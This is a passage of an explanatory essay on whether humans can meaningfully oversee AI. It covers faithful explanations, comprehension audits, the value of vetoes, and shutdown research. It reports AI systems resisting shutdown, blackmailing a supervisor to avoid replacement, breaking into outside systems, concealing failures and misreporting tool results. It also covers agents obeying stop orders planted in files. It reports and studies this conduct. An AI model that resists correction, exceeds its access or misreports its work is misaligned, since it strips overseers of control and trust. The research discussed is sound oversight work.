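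The company could test the explanation by running the same situation in a simulator with a cool transformer. If the system still opens the line, the overload was not necessary for the order. But the test doesn't reveal the real reason, and running it for each of 2,000 orders would add to the work the explanations were supposed to reduce.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which current AI agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures. Agents also misreport what their software tools returned, and one cited study found that efforts to improve models' "reasoning" made errors involving tools more common. A longer chain of reasoning therefore does not guarantee a more accurate account.

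People are poor at judging whether an AI system's output is reliable. Users have taken a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers have trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and have assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

A persuasive explanation can make an overseer worse at telling good orders from bad ones. Suppose the grid company hires enough operators to study all 2,000 orders. Without explanations, they refuse 12 of the 20 bad orders and 198 of the 1,980 good ones, so *h* is 0.6, *f* is 0.1 and the difference is 0.5. The company then adds explanations that are equally convincing for good and bad orders. The operators now refuse 4 bad orders and 99 good ones, and the difference falls to 0.15. False alarms have halved, which the company may well count as progress, but the number of bad orders that get through has doubled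 from 8 to 16.

An operator does not always need a faithful explanation to judge an order. A mathematician who follows every step of a proof can accept the theorem without knowing how the model found it. Similarly, if the system lists the readings and calculations behind an order, and the operator can repeat them from separate instruments, the operator has good grounds to approve it. But only a faithful explanation helps the operator predict how the system will behave tomorrow, when the transformer is cool and the quiet district is still quiet.

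A complete record of a system's calculations would be a fully faithful explanation of its decision, but nobody could read it. Any version short enough to read omits something, and if the system writes that version, it chooses what to omit. Explanations can therefore improve human understanding when people can check them independently, but they cannot guarantee that a person understands the grounds for each decision.

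### Audits of human understanding

The strongest defence of requiring comprehension makes it a condition for continuing the work. Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. They would periodically test people without AI assistance and require the institution to act if people's understanding had fallen below the threshold. Understanding probably declines gradually, so the threshold's exact position may be a matter of choice. An institution can still benefit from fixing one in advance, because otherwise it could excuse each small decline.

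Bodkin and colleagues turn this principle into a procedure for companies developing the most advanced AI. Their comprehension audits resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Each audit covers one "contribution", a piece of research or engineering with a definite purpose, such as adding a dataset or changing how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs.

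The auditors would be outside experts with long-term access to the company. They choose some contributions at random and others because nobody seems to have reviewed them closely. They study the code, experiments and records before notifying the team, then meet the team at short notice so that it has little time to cram. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but must answer in their own words. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the contribution when they approved it. Nobody has to understand everything, as long as at least one person can explain each important aspect.

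Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and to know the results well. They do not have to explain how the AI model works internally or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

If the team fails, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit may lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. A team may appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile. The company may not punish individuals for failing, because fear of punishment would encourage people to hide what they do not know. When an expert leaves an important project, the suggested time for someone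 else to acquire the missing knowledge is about two months.

Auditors need only a small sample to detect a widespread problem. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but when only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would still find at least one about 90 per cent of the time when a quarter of contributions would fail.

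If a company completed 2,000 contributions and its staff misunderstood exactly one, 17 random audits would have less than a 1 per cent chance of selecting it. Comprehension audits can therefore show that an organisation generally understands its work, but they do not ensure that someone understands each decision. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, which rejects spot checks for individual decisions, such audits would not count as a substitute for human involvement in lending.

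Bodkin and colleagues limit the audits to what competent research teams already understood before AI did much of the work, which is their answer to critics who say that nobody understands modern AI. They argue that AI review of AI cannot yet replace human understanding because nobody has proved such review adequate. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and that competition could weaken the audits over time. Bodkin and colleagues also call their grading criteria immature, and nobody has yet tried the audits in practice.

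Other industries offer some encouragement. Regulators already examine the operators of nuclear power stations, for example, and a station cannot run without qualified staff. But a reactor obeys well-established physical principles that an examiner can ask about. Someone examining a team at an AI company would have fewer settled answers to check the team's answers against.

### The price of human pace

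Comprehension audits preserve understanding by limiting AI-driven work to the pace at which people can understand it. Suppose a company's agents complete 400 contributions a month and its staff can properly understand 40. To be confident of passing any audit, the company would have to set aside the other 360, hire more researchers, or combine contributions into larger units that people understand in less detail. It would keep some of the benefit of AI, since an engineer can usually understand a program faster than they can write it, but it could no longer increase its output just by running more agents.

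Whether a company stops after a failed audit depends on its competitors, because it may lose ground to one that holds no audits. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be outside rules that bind competing companies to the same standard. Without such rules, each company has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first.

In other settings, waiting does harm. A research team can put off an experiment for a month, but if a grid operator takes 12 minutes to review an order that must take effect in half a second, the delay may cause the blackout that the order would have prevented. The power company could audit the design of its switching system, which changes slowly, but not the orders the system issues.

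Money and coordination would not help if no researcher could understand a better way to train models. Everyone would fail the audit, and the company would have to abandon the method even if it was safe. The audit would stop useful methods along with dangerous ones, like the operator who refuses every order. That protection may be sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means giving up the more capable system's best work.

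The alternative is to exempt whatever people cannot understand. Comprehension audits already do this for the inner workings of models, where contributors need to know only what the industry generally knows. The exemption is reasonable today because no team could meet a stricter standard. But it could grow if AI systems designed more of the training process and researchers everywhere understood less of it. A team could then pass while understanding less and less of what determines how the model behaves.

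Passing an audit also doesn't show that the work is safe. A team may explain its design correctly and still miss a subtle flaw, especially one that a more capable system introduced. The audit tests the team's understanding, which helps people recognise bad work, but it doesn't measure how often they catch it.

### What people could still understand

People may be able to understand the rules a system works under long after they have stopped understanding its individual decisions. All the grid system's orders might fall under a dozen standing rules, such as never cutting power to a hospital. The number of rules need not grow with the number of orders, and the company can give its engineers months to study the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people need not review every action or understand every internal computation, provided that safeguards such as bounded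 permissions keep consequential activity within limits they can assess.

As a system becomes more capable, the limits set on it will probably remain the easiest thing for people to understand. An operator can know what it means for a power line to carry no more than its rated load without knowing why the system chose that line. The limit is stated in human terms, so it stays just as clear when the system improves. But the system may still break a limit that people understand, or cause harm while staying within it.

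Interfaces, the points at which a system receives information and acts on the world, should also remain understandable if people keep them simple. The operator can learn which 300 breakers the system controls, which sensors it reads and whether it can send messages outside the company. They then know what the system can act on directly, which matters if it behaves unexpectedly. They still know much less about what it can achieve, because thousands of ordinary breaker movements can combine into an effect that no one foresees. If the system can also persuade people, its messages may have effects well beyond the equipment it controls.

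Many people expect humans to keep the strategic decisions and leave the details to machines. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI objected in a comment that this assumes a limit on how capable AI will become. The objection is a good one if the claim is that people will always make better strategic decisions than machines. But people can understand a goal well enough to choose it, even if a machine would have chosen a better one. Town council members, for example, can decide that hospitals should get power before factories without being experts in power distribution.

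The passages that the reader quotes contain a more serious difficulty. People often discover what they want by looking at a concrete proposal, and if they can't understand it, they lose the chance to notice what is missing. A chief executive who sees the blueprint for a new factory, for example, may realise that she left an important aim out of her instructions. The council might tell the grid system to minimise the total hours that customers spend without power, and approve a plan that does so. If nobody can follow it, the council may not learn until winter that the plan saves hours by cutting off the same remote village every time.

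## What is a veto worth if the human cannot tell when to use it?

The town council that can't understand its plan for the grid can still vote the plan down, and a veto criterion requires no more than that. A more capable system might resist shutdown, make people dependent on it or talk them out of stopping it. If we set those dangers aside and assume that the grid operator's stop button always works in time, the operator has power and independence. The value of the veto then depends on discrimination, the operator's ability to tell when to use it.

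### The arithmetic of refusing orders

Suppose each sound order gains 1 unit of value, each harmful order loses 200, and a refused order gains and loses nothing. If 1 per cent of orders are harmful, as in the original example of 20 in 2,000, running every order yields 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200, or −1.01 per order, so the company would do better to switch the system off. If only 0.1 per cent are harmful, running every order yields +0.80 per order, and the system is worth having even if nobody supervises it.

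An operator who refuses some orders but can't tell which are harmful refuses harmful and sound orders at the same rate. If that rate is *r*, the average value per order is (1 − *r*) times what it would be without the operator. The best rate is therefore 1, which means stopping every order, if running them all would lose value, and 0 if it would gain value. An operator who decides by coin toss halves the loss in the first case and the gain in the second.

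| Operator | Value per order, 1% harmful | Value per order, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops an order | −1.01 | +0.80 |
| Always stops | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.51 | +0.40 |
| Stops 90% of harmful orders and 10% of sound ones | +0.69 | +0.88 |

The operator in the last row makes the bad system worth running. With the better system, an equally skilled operator adds only 0.08 per order, because preventing harm adds 0.18 and false alarms subtract 0.10.

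An operator who cannot tell which orders to refuse is therefore left with one choice, whether to run the system at all. Even with the power to veto any of 2,000 orders a day, they can achieve nothing more than they could with a single on/off switch.

Moderate skill may not be enough either. If 1 per cent of orders are harmful, the earlier operators who refused 60 per cent of harmful orders and 10 per cent of sound ones would bring the system's value to +0.09 per order, making it barely worth running. Persuasive explanations, which cut those refusal rates to 20 and 5 per cent, would lower the value to −0.66, and the company would be better off switching the system off.

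Under these payoffs, the operator should refuse any order with more than a 1 in 201 chance (about 0.5 per cent) of being harmful. An operator who knows nothing about a particular order can only go by the average, so they should refuse every order if 1 per cent are harmful and none if 0.1 per cent are. Information has value only if it changes some of these decisions. At 1 per cent, the operator would refuse a suspicious order anyway, so the only useful evidence is that some orders are safe enough to allow. At 0.1 per cent, a warning sign justifies a refusal only if it makes harm at least about five times as likely.

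Even to decide whether to run the system, someone must know roughly how often it does harm. On the grid that is fairly easy for frequent harms, because 20 blackouts or burnt-out transformers a day look very different from two. The rate of rare disasters is harder to estimate. If a harmful order could collapse the national network and lose 2 million units, the system would stop being worth running at about one such order in 2 million, or one every 1,000 days. At that rate, the company would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disaster in its first 1,000 days, so a clean record of nearly three years would be little help in deciding whether to keep the system on.

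### Skill and caution are different things

Signal detection theory separates how well an overseer distinguishes good work from bad from how readily they reject work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, calls the first sensitivity and the second the criterion. If a power company sends operators a memo telling them to refuse when in doubt, it changes their criterion, and they will stop more of both the harmful orders and the sound ones. The memo can't improve their sensitivity, which depends on what they can perceive. Gaube and colleagues list poor interfaces, too little time, lapses of attention and gaps in training among the things that impair sensitivity.

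A company that counts refusals can easily mistake an increase in them for better oversight. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that a more detailed account of a piece of work gives an overseer more claims to check, and that an overseer who cannot confirm them all may reject correct work. Refusals would then go up without the overseer getting any better at finding errors.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of how people use a working veto. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about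 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The evidence was available to the testers, since an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But they were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with its automated check. Its figures from ordinary use are still consistent with the test results. Users approve 97 per cent of requests, though most of these are probably harmless, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

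Suppose a grid operator refused 13.6 per cent of harmful orders and 3 per cent of sound ones. If 0.1 per cent of orders were harmful, the veto would make the average value per order slightly lower than with no operator. If 1 per cent were harmful, the veto would recover some of the loss, but running the system would still be far worse than switching it off.

Anthropic's users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, and reject 39 per cent of plans. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a dangerous one, because some probably just prefer another approach. A veto over a few large decisions may therefore get more attention than a veto over hundreds of small ones, provided that the danger is visible in the plan.

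### What a shutdown button can guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which the power to shut a system down protects the human who holds it. They call the combination shutdown instructability. In their notation, *H* = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, *S* = 0 means that the system shuts down, and *U* measures how well things turn out for the human, with zero as a neutral level. E stands for the expected value, or average over what might happen. The conditions are:

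- Obedience, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down, along with any other systems it has set to work. The "do" extends this to requests that the human would not normally make.
- Vigilance, E[*U* | information] < E[*U* if shut down | information] ⇒ *H* = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
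- Caution, E[*U* if shut down] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions has an expected outcome of zero or better. When continuing looks worse than stopping, given what the human knows, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the value of stopping. In every other situation, either the human requests shutdown anyway, with the same result, or the system continues, which is at least as good as stopping, given what the human knows. The average outcome therefore can't be lower than the average value of stopping, which caution keeps at zero or above.

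The proof fails if any condition is missing. The company goes on losing 1.01 per order if the bad grid system ignores the operator's request, or if the system would obey but the operator never makes the request. Without caution, the system could rearrange the network so that halting it would cost 500 and letting it run would cost 300. A vigilant operator would then leave it running, an obedient system would have no request to obey, and the region would lose 300. Carey and Everitt add caution to stop a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable, and they give a system in charge of an electricity network as an example of one that may be dangerous to switch off directly.

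Vigilance, as defined, requires much less than alertness. The human must request shutdown when continuing looks worse than stopping, but there is no penalty for unnecessary requests, so someone who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant. A grid operator could hold down the stop button for the whole shift without reading any orders, and the guarantee would hold, but the company would get nothing from the system.

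An operator can also be vigilant by doing nothing. If 0.1 per cent of orders are harmful and the operator cannot tell which, the expected value of continuing is +0.80 per order. The operator can let all 2,000 orders through, including the two harmful ones, and still meet the definition. Carey and Everitt note that better information about what the system will do lets a human remain vigilant while requesting shutdown less often. Vigilance protects the human from an outcome that is bad on average, while discrimination determines how much of the system's benefit remains. In the grid example, discrimination raises the value per order from zero to 0.69 with the bad system and from 0.80 to 0.88 with the good one.

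Whether an operator is vigilant depends on what counts as available information. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on the screen, so if unread text counts, most of them were not vigilant. If it doesn't, an operator could count as vigilant by not reading the screen, which would make the condition nearly worthless as a standard for people.

The definition deliberately requires the system to ensure that the human is vigilant with probability one, so a single lapse by a tired operator violates it. Carey and Everitt defend this strictness by considering changes to the human's values and to the requests that follow from them. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutdown after every such change that leaves the human's vigilance intact. Under a weaker condition, a human with some possible set of values would suffer because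 they had failed to control the system.

Engineers can't easily test for these properties. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is actually good for the human. An engineer who could write that down could build a system to pursue it directly, and there would be much less need for a veto. The properties also depend on both the system and the particular human, so a switching system that meets the definition with an experienced operator on the day shift may fail it at night with a trainee.

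### Would a helpful system ask first?

So far the operator's veto has applied to every order automatically. A system that chooses when to ask for approval needs a reason to ask, and that reason is another measure of the value of the human's judgement.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

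If the human knows *U* and chooses rationally, waiting is never a mistake, because the human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Suppose the robot runs the better grid system and cannot identify the 0.1 per cent of its orders that are harmful. Acting at once is worth 0.80 per order, and waiting for a perfect operator is worth 0.999. The difference of about 0.2 is the harm that the operator prevents.

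That gain requires the robot to be uncertain about which orders are harmful. If it already knew, it could withhold them itself and the operator would add nothing. The gain also requires the human's choice to depend on *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human presses the switch at random, the robot never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. The robot's calculation is the same as the one in the grid example.

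The paper's example of a human who should not have a veto is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows that it should drive safely to the school. The toddler might press a big red off switch at any moment, and would be unlikely to understand a real problem with the car's driving. To study less extreme cases, the paper assumes a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot is certain enough and the human errs often enough, the robot does better not to wait for the human's decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended this to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and found that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to defer.

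A designer could preserve the veto by making the robot less certain about what people want, but that makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Adding uncertainty would therefore make a grid system with thousands of possible switching sequences much less useful.

A growing capability gap puts adults in something like the toddler's position. As the system gets better at predicting what people want, it has less to learn from their decisions. If its orders also become harder to judge, people misjudge them more often. Both changes give the system less reason to wait, even though it is trying to help.

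### When the AI knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each see only part of the situation, though both want the same outcome and the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on just one of the two. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth zero:

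| User's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. The user does not know what kind of code the assistant has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 1.

The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average across the two versions. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The expected payoff over both kinds of code is 7/4, the best the pair can achieve without talking to each other.

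The user gives up part of her veto for this. In one case out of four, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0 and the pair lose 1. She would have stopped it if she had known that the code was legacy and the version was 2.0, and had been given the chance.

Garber and colleagues also prove two general results. When the human knows everything the AI knows, the pair can do as well as possible if the AI always waits for her decision. When the AI knows everything the human knows, they can do as well as possible if the AI never waits. The second result holds even if the AI doesn't know everything about the world.

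On the grid, that would mean a system that sees everything on the operator's screen, knows everything the operator knows about the district, and fully understands what the customers want. In this model the operator's veto would be worth nothing, because using it could only lead to the decision the system would have made anyway or to a worse one.

An obvious remedy is to give the human more information, but this can backfire. In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

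| User's computer | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time. She refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1, which she can't tell apart, and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she can refuse type B code when it would cause the loss of 5 and accept it otherwise, but only if she knows the code is type B. So the assistant runs type A code without asking, which lets her infer that any request is for type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant defers to her less often.

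If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. In the first file example, one word about the code would be enough, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. This is not guaranteed if the AI can report only part of what it has observed. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one message to the set the AI can send changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. A system that bases an order on 50,000 sensor readings can give an operator only a partial report.

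Less deference means a higher payoff in these examples, but Garber and colleagues say it could still be a problem because the payoff might leave out some of what people care about. For instance, the user might mind an assistant running code on her computer without asking, even when the assistant was right to expect a good result.

The results also depend on the strong assumptions that the human is rational, that asking her has no downside, and that both sides know the rules of the game. In practice, an operator who spends 12 minutes reviewing one order has less time for others. The game also lasts only one round, so the human can't learn from the AI's past behavior.

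The most important assumption is that the human and the AI have the same payoffs. An AI that knows more than the human and wants what she wants can reasonably decide alone, but if its aims differ from hers, its knowledge makes it more dangerous. People insist on a veto largely because they aren't sure which kind of AI they have. The veto can protect them from an AI with different aims, but only if someone notices when to use it.

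### Stopping everything

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they got in on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that an investigation had identified its own models as the source. OpenAI therefore took up to ten days after the break-in to recognise what its agents had done. It could have stopped its test at any point, but this veto did not help Hugging Face while OpenAI did not know it needed to use it.

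Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The company later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. The same staff may have correctly dismissed many other alerts, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how good their judgement was overall.

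OpenAI has since changed the rule for such decisions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the responsible teams 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In signal detection terms, the rule lowers the evidence needed to stop without making the staff any better at recognising trouble. That makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary pause, just as the grid operator should refuse an order at a 0.5 per cent risk of harm.

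The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI has built a central system that halts a research job within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. In July, though, recognising the need to intervene took days.

The company also used a much coarser veto. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1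 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses worked as vetoes. Training stopped, and the company used the time to change the conditions under which it would continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the September pause, the company set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found before training resumed. Most of the evidence for these improvements comes from OpenAI itself. But to stop training, managers needed only enough evidence to conclude that continuing was too risky, and did not have to judge thousands of individual actions.

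A company can also use a coarse veto before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

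Training is unusually easy to stop, because halting a run delays its developer and costs it money but does not cut off anyone's electricity. It comes close to meeting Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. The power company could stop its switching system for 11 days only if it still had people who could run the network by hand. Even if they could do so without causing harm, the company would lose the system's benefits. If 0.1 per cent of orders were harmful, an 11-day stop would forgo about 17,600 units of value, as much as 88 harmful orders would destroy.

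Someone must also decide when to end a pause, and that takes more knowledge than deciding to stop. Doubt is enough reason to stop a training run, but to restart it the company needs grounds for thinking the danger has fallen. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and was pausing its most capable models again within a month. The restart may still have been reasonable, since the company says it contained the September incident. Anthropic faces the same decision in January, and Amodei has said the delay will continue if he is not satisfied with progress on security by then.

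## Would a more capable system leave the veto working

The grid's stop button has always worked so far, and the operator has always decided independently whether to press it. Either could change if a more capable system can resist the order to stop, make the grid too dependent on it to shut it down, or persuade the operator to leave it running. Resistance and dependence would take away the operator's power to stop the system, and persuasion would take away their independence in deciding, but the operator would keep the formal right to refuse in all three cases.

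### Why a system might avoid being switched off

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. A grid system designed to minimise the hours customers spend without power has a similar reason to make a shutdown less likely if it predicts that it would do this better than whoever took over. Neither system needs to be given a goal of survival, and the same reasoning applies to almost any objective that takes time to achieve.

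*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument from shutdown to correction. Suppose the company realises that an hour without power matters more at a hospital than at a warehouse, and wants to change the system's aim to reflect this. The change is a loss by the standard of the old aim, because the system would stop pursuing that aim. The system may understand that the company intended something else and still have this reason to resist. It may also have a reason to hide the difference between its aim and the company's intention until the company can no longer correct it.

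A corrigible system cooperates with correction in spite of these incentives. Soares and his co-authors set four minimum requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

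Rewarding the system for stopping might meet the first requirement, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose a system scores 100 for an uninterrupted day's work, and there is an even chance that the operator will stop it. By giving up 5 points of work, it could guarantee either that the operator never presses the stop button or that they do. If being stopped earns less than 90, the system does best by preventing the press. If it earns more than 100, the system does best by provoking the press, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general when the reward is too low or too high. A reward of exactly 100 makes the system indifferent to the button, but also gives it no reason to repair the button.

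Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much the argument from goals can prove. People often use this argument to answer the suggestion that someone could switch off an AI system before it caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that resisting people would set back that goal. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe. Supporters of the argument must therefore also show that the system will care too little about people to stop even after an urgent warning, and Thorstad thinks they have not.

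Thorstad is equally doubtful about the mathematical versions. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many environments, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, which usually means staying on. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals is little evidence of how a particular system will behave. Another proof assumes that a trained system is equally likely to have any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, a model that has learnt not to steal a garden snake might well steal an albino one because its training included no albino snakes, but current models generalise better than that.

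Thorstad's objections weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe, but the grid operator also needs a veto that can prevent smaller harms, such as a burnt-out transformer or a three-hour blackout. A system that respects people might still conclude that the operator is wrong about a transformer. If it stops only because it respects people's wishes, the veto depends on it continuing to respect them. Thorstad also deliberately sets aside the requirements concerning deception, repair and the preservation of control.

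### What the shutdown experiments found

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A message telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even when the message put shutdown above every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of runs.

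The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers put their standing instructions in a "system prompt", which should carry more weight than a user's message. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, notes that models resisted more often when Schlatter's team moved the instruction there.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argue that unclear instructions explain resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. Their team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure that counted any delay as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of runs, and in 84 per cent when the team told it to allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the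 team added that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models complied every time under the clearer instructions, and all three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

A critic in the discussion under that post replied that the worry had never been about a survival instinct. The critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is following the same logic as the coffee machine, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that logic in one situation. A defender of the results answered that the problem becomes much more manageable if people can reliably set a model's priorities in plain language. The two sides mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether models will keep following instructions as developers train them to pursue longer tasks.

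Unclear instructions explain less of the behaviour in another test from 2025, in which Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 a set of fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested also resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and faced only the threat of replacement. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and doubt that the scenario was real.

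Shutdown resistance is less common in more ordinary situations. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent motives for misaligned behaviour, at roughly 16 per cent.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates still after inserting stop requests into recordings of AI agents doing software work. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator. The team tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, inserting six versions of the request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, reached 11.7 per cent on one set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6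 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of these failures. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request's signature. Some models said they wanted to finish the task. Another model, Kimi K3, was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and it treated the order as a reason to work faster.

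When there was no way to check signatures, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23 per cent, and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. But if an agent obeys every order to stop, anyone who can put text in front of it has a veto. When the researchers planted false orders in files that the agents read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Fable 5 in one. The operator's veto therefore depends on whether the system can recognise the operator.

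The harm from non-compliance depends on which refusals a system ignores as well as how many. In the earlier example, the grid operator correctly refuses 18 of the day's 20 harmful orders and mistakenly refuses 198 sound ones. If the system ignores eight of these 216 refusals (3.7 per cent) at random, the average value per order falls only from 0.69 to 0.63. If all eight are refusals of harmful orders, it falls to −0.11, and the company would do better to switch the system off. Software tests with nothing serious at stake can't show which pattern to expect when a system is confident that its overseer is wrong.

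### Designs for a system that accepts shutdown

Instructions compete with whatever reason a system has to keep running. Several researchers have tried to remove that reason.

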